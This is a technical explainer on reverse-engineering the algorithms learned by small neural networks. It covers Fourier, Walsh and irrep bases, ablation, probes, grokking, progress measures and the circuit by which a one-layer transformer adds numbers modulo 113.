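# How to make the algorithms learned by neural networks readable: choosing a basis, working out the circuit and measuring progress in training

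## Bases, circuits and progress measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the function gives good answers on a set of examples, so no person writes the procedure that the trained network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover this procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and answer.

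The numbers a network learns in training are hard to interpret in their raw form. Much of the work therefore involves rewriting them in a better basis, which is a set of directions used as coordinate axes. In a well-chosen basis, the computation may look simple enough to describe as a circuit, the part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. Once researchers know the circuit, they can examine copies of the network saved during training to find out when the circuit formed.

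### What a small network computes

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing their sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 and 20 give 7. The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, but with only one layer.

The network takes three symbols as input: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that marks the symbol's position. An attention layer then carries information from a and b to the equals sign. Each of its four heads gives every position a weight, multiplies the vectors there by a matrix and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the equals sign. We write x for the vector after all four additions.

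Next the network multiplies x by a matrix W₁ to get 512 numbers and applies the ReLU function to each one. ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. These 512 units are the neurons. A matrix W₂ brings their outputs back to 128 numbers, the network adds them to x, and a last matrix U produces 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. Leaving out a constant offset, the whole second half is

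logits = U (x + W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)).

Most of the network's operations are linear, meaning they multiply their input by a fixed matrix. The exceptions are ReLU and the attention weights, which depend on the input. They matter because a chain of linear maps is equivalent to a single linear map, which cannot do modular addition on inputs like these.

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, computed from the logits, that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over many inputs. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73; the trained network reached 0.00000024. Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the fraction of inputs for which the correct answer has the highest logit. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, the training set, and kept the rest as a test set to check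 whether it could answer questions it had not been trained on.

At each training step, gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss, and weight decay shrinks it by a small fraction. A weight w becomes (1 − λ)w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w), where η sets the size of the step and λ the strength of the decay. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss therefore gradually shrinks towards zero.

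### Changing the basis

A layer's activations form a vector, and there are many ways to write a vector in coordinates. Take a layer with two units that carries two signals, s and t, and suppose that training has left the units with activations

h₁ = (s − t)/√2 and h₂ = (s + t)/√2.

Each unit's activation depends on both signals. When s is 3 and t is 1, the activations are 1.41 and 2.83, neither of which equals s or t. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. These simplify to u = s and v = t, so the same vector now has the coordinates 3 and 1.

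The next layer's weights must change to match. For example, a unit that computed √2h₁ + √2h₂, which equals 2s, had weights (1.41, 1.41), and in the new coordinates its weights are (2, 0). Every output stays the same, and both the activations and the weights are easier to read.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that multiplying a vector by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, leaves the model the same but completely changes the vector's coordinates. This is true of the 128-number vector x in the addition network, so there is no reason to expect its 57th coordinate, for example, to mean anything by itself.

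ReLU takes the freedom away because it acts on each coordinate separately. In the two-unit example, let s be 1 and t be 3, so that the activations are −1.41 and 2.83. ReLU turns them into 0 and 2.83, which is (2, 2) in the rotated coordinates. Rotating before applying ReLU gives (1, 3) instead, so replacing the neurons with rotated versions of themselves would change what the network computes. One can still describe the neurons' outputs in another basis to read them. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron basis, in which each coordinate is one neuron's activation, a privileged basis.

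Privileged directions need not be meaningful. The nonlinearity makes training more likely to line up meaningful directions with neurons, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In tests on networks that compress and rebuild images, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that activations cluster along the privileged directions in the larger networks but avoid them in some of the smaller ones.

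The rotation above was easy to find because s and t were given. In a trained network, the corresponding variables are not known in advance, and there are infinitely many possible rotations. The choice of basis is therefore a hypothesis about the network and needs evidence.

### Circuits, ablation, explained variance and probes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit formally by representing the network's computation as a graph. The nodes are components or features, the edges are the flow of information between them, and a circuit is a subgraph whose parts together produce some behavior. A well-known example in language models consists of two attention heads. The first records at each position which word came just before it. The second uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the logit of the word that followed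 it.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers remove it and see what changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this operation, called ablation, as the simplest intervention on a network. Researchers can set the component's activations to zero, set them to their average, or copy in values from a different input. In the addition network, x reaches the logits both through the neurons and by a direct route around them. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the direct route, accuracy did not change. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with averages. Although the loss had increased three- or fourfold, it was still negligible, so they reasonably decided to ignore the route. The example shows that the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value and the metric. Ablations are also harder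 to interpret when many neurons jointly represent one thing, because damaging a few of them then disturbs several computations at once.

A proposed formula for some part of the network raises a different question, namely how closely it matches the actual numbers. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is

FVE = 1 − (variance of the formula's errors) / (variance of the quantity itself).

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely a formula fits a set of values. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) approximated all 120 of a network's logits with a weighted sum of two functions, which gave an FVE of 84.8%. Replacing the real logits with this approximation reduced the test loss by 70%, so most of what the formula left out was noise that made the answers slightly worse.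 FVE doesn't directly measure which part of the variation the network needs.

A linear probe tests what information a layer makes available. It is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, which researchers fit to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is there in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on it. A probe can also succeed through its own capacity to fit patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same kind of probe to random labels as a baseline.

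### Three test tasks

Researchers developed these methods largely on three tasks.

In modular addition, the task described above, the network receives a and b and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

In the sparse parity task, the input is a string of n random bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the bits at k secretly chosen positions. If the chosen positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1) has the answer +1. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used, among others, the case of 3 positions out of 50, which allows 19,600 possible rules. The task is hard because a guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the correct answers exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right.

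In permutation composition, the task is to find the result of applying two rearrangements in succession. Five objects have 120 possible orderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. The order of the inputs matters, unlike in addition. For example, swapping the first two cards in a row and then the second and third gives a different row from making the same swaps in reverse order. Chughtai and colleagues chose the task for its generality, since every finite group (a set with a well-behaved rule for combining its members) is contained in some group of permutations. They treat modular addition as a special case of the same problem.

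All three tasks are attractive to study because they have a finite set of inputs and rest on long-established mathematics. With only 12,769 or 14,400 inputs, researchers can check an explanation against every one, although long parity strings do require sampling. They can also use the mathematics to find candidate bases, such as waves for modular addition, and to work out what a correct algorithm could look like before examining the network.

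In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) presented every number or permutation to the network as an arbitrary symbol with no digits or internal structure, and compared the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. They point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 have the same table with the elements renamed, so no network trained this way could tell them apart. Any structure found in the trained network must have come from the pattern of answers.

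### Grokking, and what the curves hide

Power and colleagues also found that a network can fit its training data early and start to succeed on unseen data only much later, a phenomenon they named grokking. In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. For much of the wait, its loss on these unseen questions rose.

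The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On permutation composition, when training used 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two curves rise roughly together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table.

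The role of weight decay is less clear. Of the methods Power and colleagues tried, it helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most alternatives. Yet their million-step run used none, while Nanda and colleagues could not get their networks to grok without weight decay or some other constraint on the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and also made it disappear on algorithmic tasks, which suggests that it depends on training conditions as much as on the task.

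Training loss and test accuracy reveal little about what a network is learning during the wait before it generalizes. Training loss is close to zero whether the network has memorized each training answer or learned to add. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish the intermediate stages either, because a partly learned algorithm raises it only once the correct answer scores higher than every other answer.

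Sparse parity has the same problem without any memorizing, since Barak and colleagues mostly trained on fresh examples at every step. Accuracy stayed at chance level for a long time and then rose sharply, but the weights attached to the hidden positions were growing steadily in the meantime. Training does not appear to be a random search for those positions, since some runs should then succeed early, and none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights and hardly on which examples it received.

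### Progress measures

Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" for a single number, computed from the state of the network during training, that predicts how long success will take. One of their measures is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. Nanda and colleagues add that the number should change smoothly, move before performance jumps and have a causal link to the jump. The causal condition rules out measures such as the number of training steps so far, which also rises smoothly before the jump but doesn't explain it.

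The surest way to establish the causal link is to know the circuit, because one can then measure how well the network performs with only that circuit, or without it, at every stage of training. But researchers usually derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to copies saved earlier in training, so they are better for explaining a jump afterwards than for forecasting one. Barez and colleagues add that grokking experiments differ from language model training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results hold for language models.

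A researcher first chooses a basis, since the circuit may be invisible in the wrong one, and then works out a circuit from the weights and activations. The next step is to consider rival explanations, because quite different algorithms can give identical answers. For example, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks compose permutations by turning them into matrices and multiplying these, while *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) describes networks trained on the same task as sorting permutations into equal-sized classes. A good fit to the outputs cannot settle such a dispute, so the researcher has to test the remaining explanation with ablations and other interventions on the network. Measuring the circuit through training comes last, since a measure based on a mistaken circuit would track the growth of something the network does not use.

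## Choosing a basis from the symmetry of the task

A symmetry of a task is a change to the input that changes the correct answer in a predictable way. In addition modulo p, raising the input a by 1 always raises the answer by 1, with p − 1 wrapping round to 0. The outputs of any network that adds correctly must follow the same rule, so it is reasonable to describe the network with functions that behave simply when a shifts.

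### Waves and shifts

The simplest possibility is that a shift only multiplies the function by a constant, so that f(a + 1) = c f(a) for every a. Repeating the shift gives f(a) = cᵃ f(0). After p shifts a is back where it started, so cᵖ must equal 1. The solutions are the complex numbers c = e^(2πik/p) for k = 0, 1, ..., p − 1, where e^(iθ) is shorthand for cos θ + i sin θ. The functions with this property are therefore the waves

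f(a) = e^(2πika/p) = cos(2πka/p) + i sin(2πka/p)

and their multiples. The number k is the frequency.

Since a network's weights are real numbers, researchers usually treat the cosine and the sine as two separate functions. Shifting a by 1 rotates the pair through the angle 2πk/p, which mixes the two with each other but not with functions of any other frequency. Frequencies k and p − k give the same pair apart from a sign, so an odd p has (p − 1)/2 different nonzero frequencies, or 56 for p = 113. Their cosines and sines, together with the constant function, make p functions, and any function of a can be written as a weighted sum of them.

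The discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each wave a function contains:

F(k) = Σₐ f(a) e^(−2πika/p), and in reverse f(a) = (1/p) Σₖ F(k) e^(2πika/p).

This is an ordinary change of basis. It starts from the one-hot basis, in which each basis vector is 1 for a single number and 0 for all the others, so that a function's coordinates are just its values. For p = 5 the two cosines have these values:

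| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2πa/5) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| cos(4πa/5) | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The function cos(4πa/5) has five nonzero entries in the one-hot basis but only one nonzero coefficient in the Fourier basis, at frequency 2. It has no component along the frequency-1 wave cos(2πa/5), because multiplying the two functions at each value of a and adding the products gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Other functions are simpler in the one-hot basis. The function that is 1 at a = 0 and 0 elsewhere has one nonzero entry there, but it has three terms in the Fourier basis: 1/5 + (2/5)cos(2πa/5) + (2/5)cos(4πa/5).

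A neuron's activation depends on both inputs, so its values fill a p × p grid. The transform in two dimensions is

F(k, l) = Σₐ Σ_b f(a, b) e^(−2πi(ka + lb)/p).

If f depends only on the sum a + b modulo p, every Fourier coefficient with k ≠ l is zero. When p is 113, at most 113 of the 12,769 coefficients are nonzero. When p is 5, a neuron that computes cos(4π(a + b)/5) has nonzero values in all 25 cells of its grid, but it can be written with two products of waves, as cos(4πa/5)cos(4πb/5) − sin(4πa/5)sin(4πb/5).

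### Parity and multiplication

In the sparse parity task, the relevant change is flipping one input bit between +1 and −1. A flip multiplies a product of bits by −1 if the product includes that bit, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Products of bits therefore take the place of waves, and together they form the Walsh basis. For two bits, the basis is 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. In general, n bits have 2ⁿ products, as many as there are input strings.

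The correct answer in this task is one of these products, so its expansion has a single nonzero coefficient, out of about 10¹⁵ when the string has 50 bits. Barak and colleagues note that any two different products are uncorrelated over random inputs, like the two cosines above.

Multiplication modulo a prime requires reordering the numbers first. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. Every nonzero number is therefore a power of 2, which makes 2 a generator. Since 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², we can multiply them by adding the exponents modulo 4. The sum is 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2¹ = 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Listing the numbers by exponent turns the multiplication table into an addition table, so the suitable waves are waves in the exponent. Zero is excluded because it is not a power of the generator.

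Work on this task shows how a poor choice of basis can mislead. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, applied the ordinary Fourier transform to networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They found a few strong frequencies for addition but roughly equal amounts of every frequency for multiplication, and concluded that multiplication needs quite different representations. A simpler explanation comes from a result in number theory that goes back to Gauss. Any non-constant complex wave in the exponent contains every nonzero ordinary frequency at exactly the same strength.

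Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and transformed its embedding matrix twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once ordered by powers of 3. The usual order gave a flat spectrum, while the new order gave four strong frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). With the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy (the sum of squared coefficients) at one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Both spectra describe the same weights, so the difference comes entirely from the basis. About 80% of training runs from different random starting weights ended with this mechanism.

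### Groups, cosets and irreps

Addition modulo p, multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo a prime, and permutation composition are all group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must satisfy (xy)z = x(yz), one element (the identity) must leave every other element unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. Multiplication modulo 165 fails the last condition even when zero is excluded, because 5 × 33 leaves remainder 0 and so 5 has no inverse. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) handles such cases with a Fourier basis built in blocks. It reports that across ten runs per modulus, the strongest frequencies varied but the block structure stayed the same.

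The six rearrangements of a row of three cards form a group in which the order of applying them matters. We can label each rearrangement by the row it makes out of 123. The identity is 123, and 213 swaps the first two places. These two form a subgroup, a subset that is itself a group, because applying one of them after the other, or the same one twice, always gives one of the two.

Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset. If the subgroup member comes first, card 3 is still in last place when the fixed rearrangement begins, so all the results have card 3 in the same place. The cosets are then {123, 213}, {132, 231} and {312, 321}. If the subgroup member comes second, it cannot change which card is last, so the cosets are the sets of rows that end in the same card: {123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321}. Mathematicians distinguish the two kinds as left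 and right cosets.

For some subgroups the two kinds of coset coincide. For example, the rearrangements 123, 231 and 312 take an even number of swaps, and the other three take an odd number. Whether two rearrangements are each even or odd determines whether their combination is even or odd. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* notes that for five or more objects, no other nontrivial division into cosets has this property.

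A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is irreducible, or an irrep, if no change of basis splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the symmetries of a triangle, which form the same group as the rearrangements of three cards. This group has three irreps. The first assigns 1 to every element, and the second assigns +1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones. The third assigns each rearrangement the 2 × 2 matrix of the rotation or reflection that produces it when the cards are at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

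The larger matrices are necessary because ordinary numbers give the same product in either order. Rotating by 120 degrees and reflecting in the horizontal axis have the matrices

R = [−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5] and M = [1, 0; 0, −1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The off-diagonal entries of RM are both 0.87, while those of MR are both −0.87.

We can get a basis by treating each matrix entry as a function on the group. The three irreps give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 functions, as many as the group has elements. The two numbers are equal for every finite group. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects have irreps of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120.

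These functions have the property that made waves useful. Combining x with a fixed g changes ρ(x) to ρ(g)ρ(x), so it multiplies the matrix by a constant matrix and mixes entries only within one irrep. In modular addition the irreps are the 1 × 1 matrices e^(2πika/p), and the waves reappear. The group version of the Fourier transform replaces the wave with the irrep,

F(ρ) = Σ_g f(g) ρ(g⁻¹),

and produces one matrix of coefficients for each irrep. Symmetry settles how the coefficients divide into blocks but not the axes inside a block, just as it does not settle where a wave of a given frequency starts. Strength is therefore best measured for a whole frequency or a whole irrep at a time.

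One experiment suggests that these differences between tasks also affect training. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) forced a transformer's internal vectors to have length 1, so that only their directions could carry information. This constraint suits features that lie on a circle. On addition modulo 113, it cut the average time to generalize from more than 50,000 passes over the data to about 2,400. On permutations of five objects, none of the 20 constrained runs generalized within 100,000 passes, while 16 of 20 ordinary runs did. The failure suggests that the constraint does not make all training easier, but it does not show what the ordinary networks use for permutations, which could be irreps or cosets.

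### Why sparsity counts as evidence

Any network's embedding can be written as a sum of waves, because the Fourier basis is complete, but so can a matrix of random numbers, so this is no evidence that the basis suits the network. The overall size of the coefficients is no evidence either, because the transform preserves the total of the squared entries, apart from a fixed factor. However, matrices can differ in how many of their coefficients are large. A matrix unrelated to the task would spread this total over all the frequencies, and it would be a surprising coincidence if a few were much stronger than the rest.

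This argument depends on choosing the basis before looking at the weights, because any single vector has only one nonzero coordinate in a basis that includes it. The symmetry of the task determines the basis without reference to the network, which protects against this circularity.

The first step is to find the axis of the matrix that lists the task's elements. In an addition network with p = 113, the embedding matrix has 113 rows, one for each number a, and 128 columns. Each column is a function of a, so the transform runs down the columns. A transform across the columns would mean nothing for the task because their order is arbitrary. On the output side, Furuta and colleagues transform the product of W₂ and U, which gives each neuron's effect on each logit. Here the relevant axis lists the possible answers. The two-dimensional transform applies to the grid of neuron activations over all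 pairs (a, b).

Each frequency in the embedding now has a cosine coefficient and a sine coefficient in every column. Nguyen combines them into one strength per frequency, the square root of the sum of their squares over all columns. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, then summarizes how unequal these strengths are. With the n strengths sorted so that x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ ... ≤ xₙ, it is

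G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The score is 0 when all n frequencies have equal strength and (n − 1)/n when only one has nonzero strength, which is 0.98 for 56 frequencies. Nguyen's embedding scored 0.071 with the numbers in their usual order and 0.579 with them ordered by powers of 3.

A spectrum with four clear peaks can score only 0.579 because its many weak frequencies add up. Four equal peaks and nothing else would score 0.93. If the four peaks were equally strong and the other 52 frequencies equally weak, a score of 0.579 would mean that the peaks held about 65% of the summed strength. Squaring the strengths first would raise their share to about 98%. Anyone reporting that a few components hold most of a matrix therefore needs to state whether they added up strengths or squares. The share held by the largest components is easier to picture than the Gini coefficient, but it requires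 choosing how many components to include. For individual neurons, the natural choice is one. The strongest frequency held 92.5% of an average neuron's energy in Nguyen's reordered basis, compared with 5.4% in the usual order.

Any such number should be compared with the value for a random matrix of the same shape. A 113 × 128 matrix of independent random numbers has a Gini coefficient of about 0.025, while a single random column has one of about 0.29, because averaging over many columns evens out the differences between frequencies.

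Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy shows whether the structure was there from the start. In some of Yildirim's runs, ten dimensions of the embedding began as cosines and sines at five frequencies, so finding those frequencies after training would be little evidence that training produced them. Training another copy on randomly shuffled labels shows whether fitting data and shrinking weights can produce the pattern when there is no rule to learn. Shuffling the rows of the trained matrix also takes little compute, and it keeps every weight but destroys the order of the numbers.

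Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, ran two of these controls on a different measure, an estimate of how far a network's weights can be compressed. The weights became much more compressible when the network generalized. This did not happen when the labels were random, and shuffling the trained weights undid the change. In the same networks, the Gini coefficient of the embedding stayed low during memorization and rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

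Sparsity can also come from the data. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999 and finds spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in several kinds of network. A simple count of how often each number occurs has the same peaks. The paper also proves that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover a number's remainder, because variation among numbers with the same remainder can outweigh the differences between remainders. A sparse spectrum is therefore a good reason to look for a circuit in that basis, but not proof that one exists.

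### When training provably produces these features

Theorists have tried to explain why training leads to waves and irreps. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that simplified networks use Fourier features for modular addition and irreps for general groups when they maximize the margin. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a given size. The proof concerns the solution with the largest margin, while two papers from 2026 follow the training process itself.

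He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, analyzed a network with one layer of M neurons that receives two group elements, g and h. Its logit for the answer j is

(1/M) Σₘ aₘ ξₘ(j) (θₘ(g) + φₘ(h))².

For each neuron m, the input weights θₘ and φₘ and the output weights ξₘ are lists with one number per group element, and aₘ is a positive scale. The square replaces ReLU and lets the inputs interact, since expanding it gives the term 2θₘ(g)φₘ(h).

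The theorem assumes training on the complete table, with no test set, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each list starts in a random direction and keeps length 1. The scales stay fixed at a small value, which keeps the logits near zero, so a simpler formula can approximate the usual loss. Under these conditions, with probability 1, each neuron's three lists converge to functions built from a single irrep and its complex conjugate. In modular addition, that means one frequency per neuron, and the phase of the output wave converges to the sum of the phases of the two input waves. For larger irreps, each matrix of coefficients converges to a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row.

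A small calculation shows why mixtures disappear. In the simplified loss, a neuron's contribution is a sum with one term per irrep, and each term multiplies coefficients from all three lists. Suppose a neuron in an addition network divides each list equally between two frequencies. Each coefficient is then 0.71 of its full value, so the two terms add up to 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71. A neuron with a single frequency contributes 1. Most of the proof shows that training from random weights almost never settles in a mixed state.

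The theorem describes where training on the simplified loss ends up if it runs forever. He and colleagues prove that the real loss gives nearly the same weights only for a limited time, which lengthens as the scale shrinks. In a second stage, they freeze the lists and train a shared scale. The loss then falls to zero, provided the network is wide enough and the correct answer already has the highest logit in the average over infinitely many neurons.

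They prove this last condition just for commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the constant one. This covers addition modulo an odd number but not multiplication modulo 113. The multiplication group has 112 elements, so its irreps include a wave of frequency 56 that alternates between +1 and −1 and is therefore its own conjugate. This was one of the four frequencies in Nguyen's network. For non-commutative groups the evidence is experimental, and includes a test on a group of 21 elements in which the network reached perfect accuracy.

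In the commutative case, the theorem also predicts that the neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies. The spectrum of the whole weight matrix would then be flat even though each neuron had a single frequency, so the matrix's Gini coefficient alone would not reveal the structure. Trained transformers, however, tend to use only a few frequencies across the entire network. The theorem therefore explains why single neurons are sparse, but not why the whole network is. It also assumes no weight decay and no unseen examples, and He and colleagues list the split into training and test data, and with it grokking, as an open problem.

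Marchetti and colleagues studied sequences of two or more group elements, using a squared-error loss, a polynomial in place of ReLU and starting weights that approach zero. They found that the network learns irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each irrep features in the vectors that encode the inputs. The proof assumes that neurons which have begun to grow stay with their irrep, as they did in experiments. It also assumes that the irreps differ in priority, but with one-hot inputs all the frequencies in modular addition tie, so the theorem cannot be used to predict which one the network learns first.

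The two papers differ on which irreps training favors. In the analysis by Marchetti et al., networks learn smaller irreps first when the inputs are one-hot. The effect is slight for two elements and grows with the length of the sequence. He et al. observed more neurons settling on the larger irreps, apparently because a larger irrep has more coefficients and so tends to start with a greater share of a neuron's random weights. Both results may be right, since the first concerns the order of learning, the second concerns the number of neurons, and the starting conditions differ.

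## Working out a circuit: addition modulo 113

A sparse spectrum shows which basis to use, but not what the network does with the waves. The founding study of this question worked out, step by step, how the one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It first appeared as an online post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), and Nanda and colleagues presented the full version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023.

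### The training run

Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 steps, using the whole training set of about 3,830 pairs at every step. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a strong weight decay of 1 (a common default is 0.01). AdamW multiplies the learning rate by the weight decay, so the decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step.

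Since the direct route around the neurons is negligible, the logits are close to L times the neurons' activations, where L = UW₂ is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. In the attention layer, each head at the equals sign divides nearly all its attention between a and b. The equals sign itself receives only 0.1% to 0.4% on average, and removing this share did not affect performance.

### The proposed algorithm

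The algorithm places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, each number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). At frequency 14, raising a by 1 moves the point by 14/113 of a turn, or about 45 degrees. After 113 moves the point has made exactly 14 turns and is back where it started. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and the algorithm needs no separate step for taking the remainder, because a full turn leaves a point where it was.

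The embedding matrix supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This is easy, since the matrix has a separate row for each number and can store any function of it. The attention layer and the neurons then have to produce the coordinates of the combined angle, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Only this step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so only this step needs the nonlinear parts of the network. Finally, L gives each possible answer c the score

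cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

For a given answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can be weights in L and the step is linear. The score is 1 when the angle w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns and lower otherwise. Because 113 is prime, the angle is a whole number of turns only when c is the correct answer.

An example is 100 + 20 at frequency 14. Dividing 14 × 100 by 113 leaves a remainder of 44, so 100 is at 44/113 of a turn, with coordinates (−0.77, 0.64). Similarly, 20 is at 54/113 of a turn, with coordinates (−0.99, 0.14). The identities give 0.67 for the cosine of the combined angle and −0.74 for the sine. These are the coordinates of the point at 98/113 of a turn, which is the point for 7 because 14 × 7 = 98. The answer 7 therefore scores 0.67² + 0.74², which is 1 apart from rounding.

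Nanda and colleagues named the algorithm Fourier multiplication. Later papers also call it the Clock, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, the answer 15 scores almost as well as 7. It is eight off, and 14 × 8 is 112, so its point is only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and its score is 0.998. Every other frequency has near misses that are just as close, but at different distances from the correct answer. The network exploits this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found five that matter in their main network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, they give these scores for 100 + 20:

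| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 (one off) | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 (eight off) | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 (sixteen off) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The answer 15 scores low mainly because frequency 35 places it almost exactly opposite the correct answer on the circle. The highest-scoring wrong answers are those that differ from the correct one by 16, and the correct answer leads them by 2.41. With a single frequency, the lead is only 0.0015.

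A network can make up for a small lead by multiplying all the scores by a large factor, but this takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. To reduce the loss to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the five waves would each need a factor of about 7, while a single wave would need a factor of more than 10,000.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to put the correct answer well ahead of every other. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of 0.4. They also counted the frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli and found that the number grew logarithmically. This helps to explain why a transformer can work with only a handful of frequencies. It does not explain why networks with one layer of neurons and no trainable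 embedding learn all of them, which McCracken and colleagues leave as an open question.

### Waves in the embedding and the attention

If the network uses this algorithm, its embedding matrix should consist mostly of a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that six of the 56 frequencies had non-negligible strength, and five of those were the key frequencies. According to a footnote in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the sixth was frequency 31, which the neurons do not use significantly, for reasons that remain unclear.

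The attention weights turned out to be waves as well. The share of attention that a head gives to a is close to

1/2 + g(a) − g(b),

where g is a wave with a single frequency: 35 in one head, 52 in another and 42 in the remaining two. This formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in each head's weights. The softmax function that produces attention weights is not linear in general, but here it behaves almost as if it were. When Nanda and colleagues replaced it with a straight line, the loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

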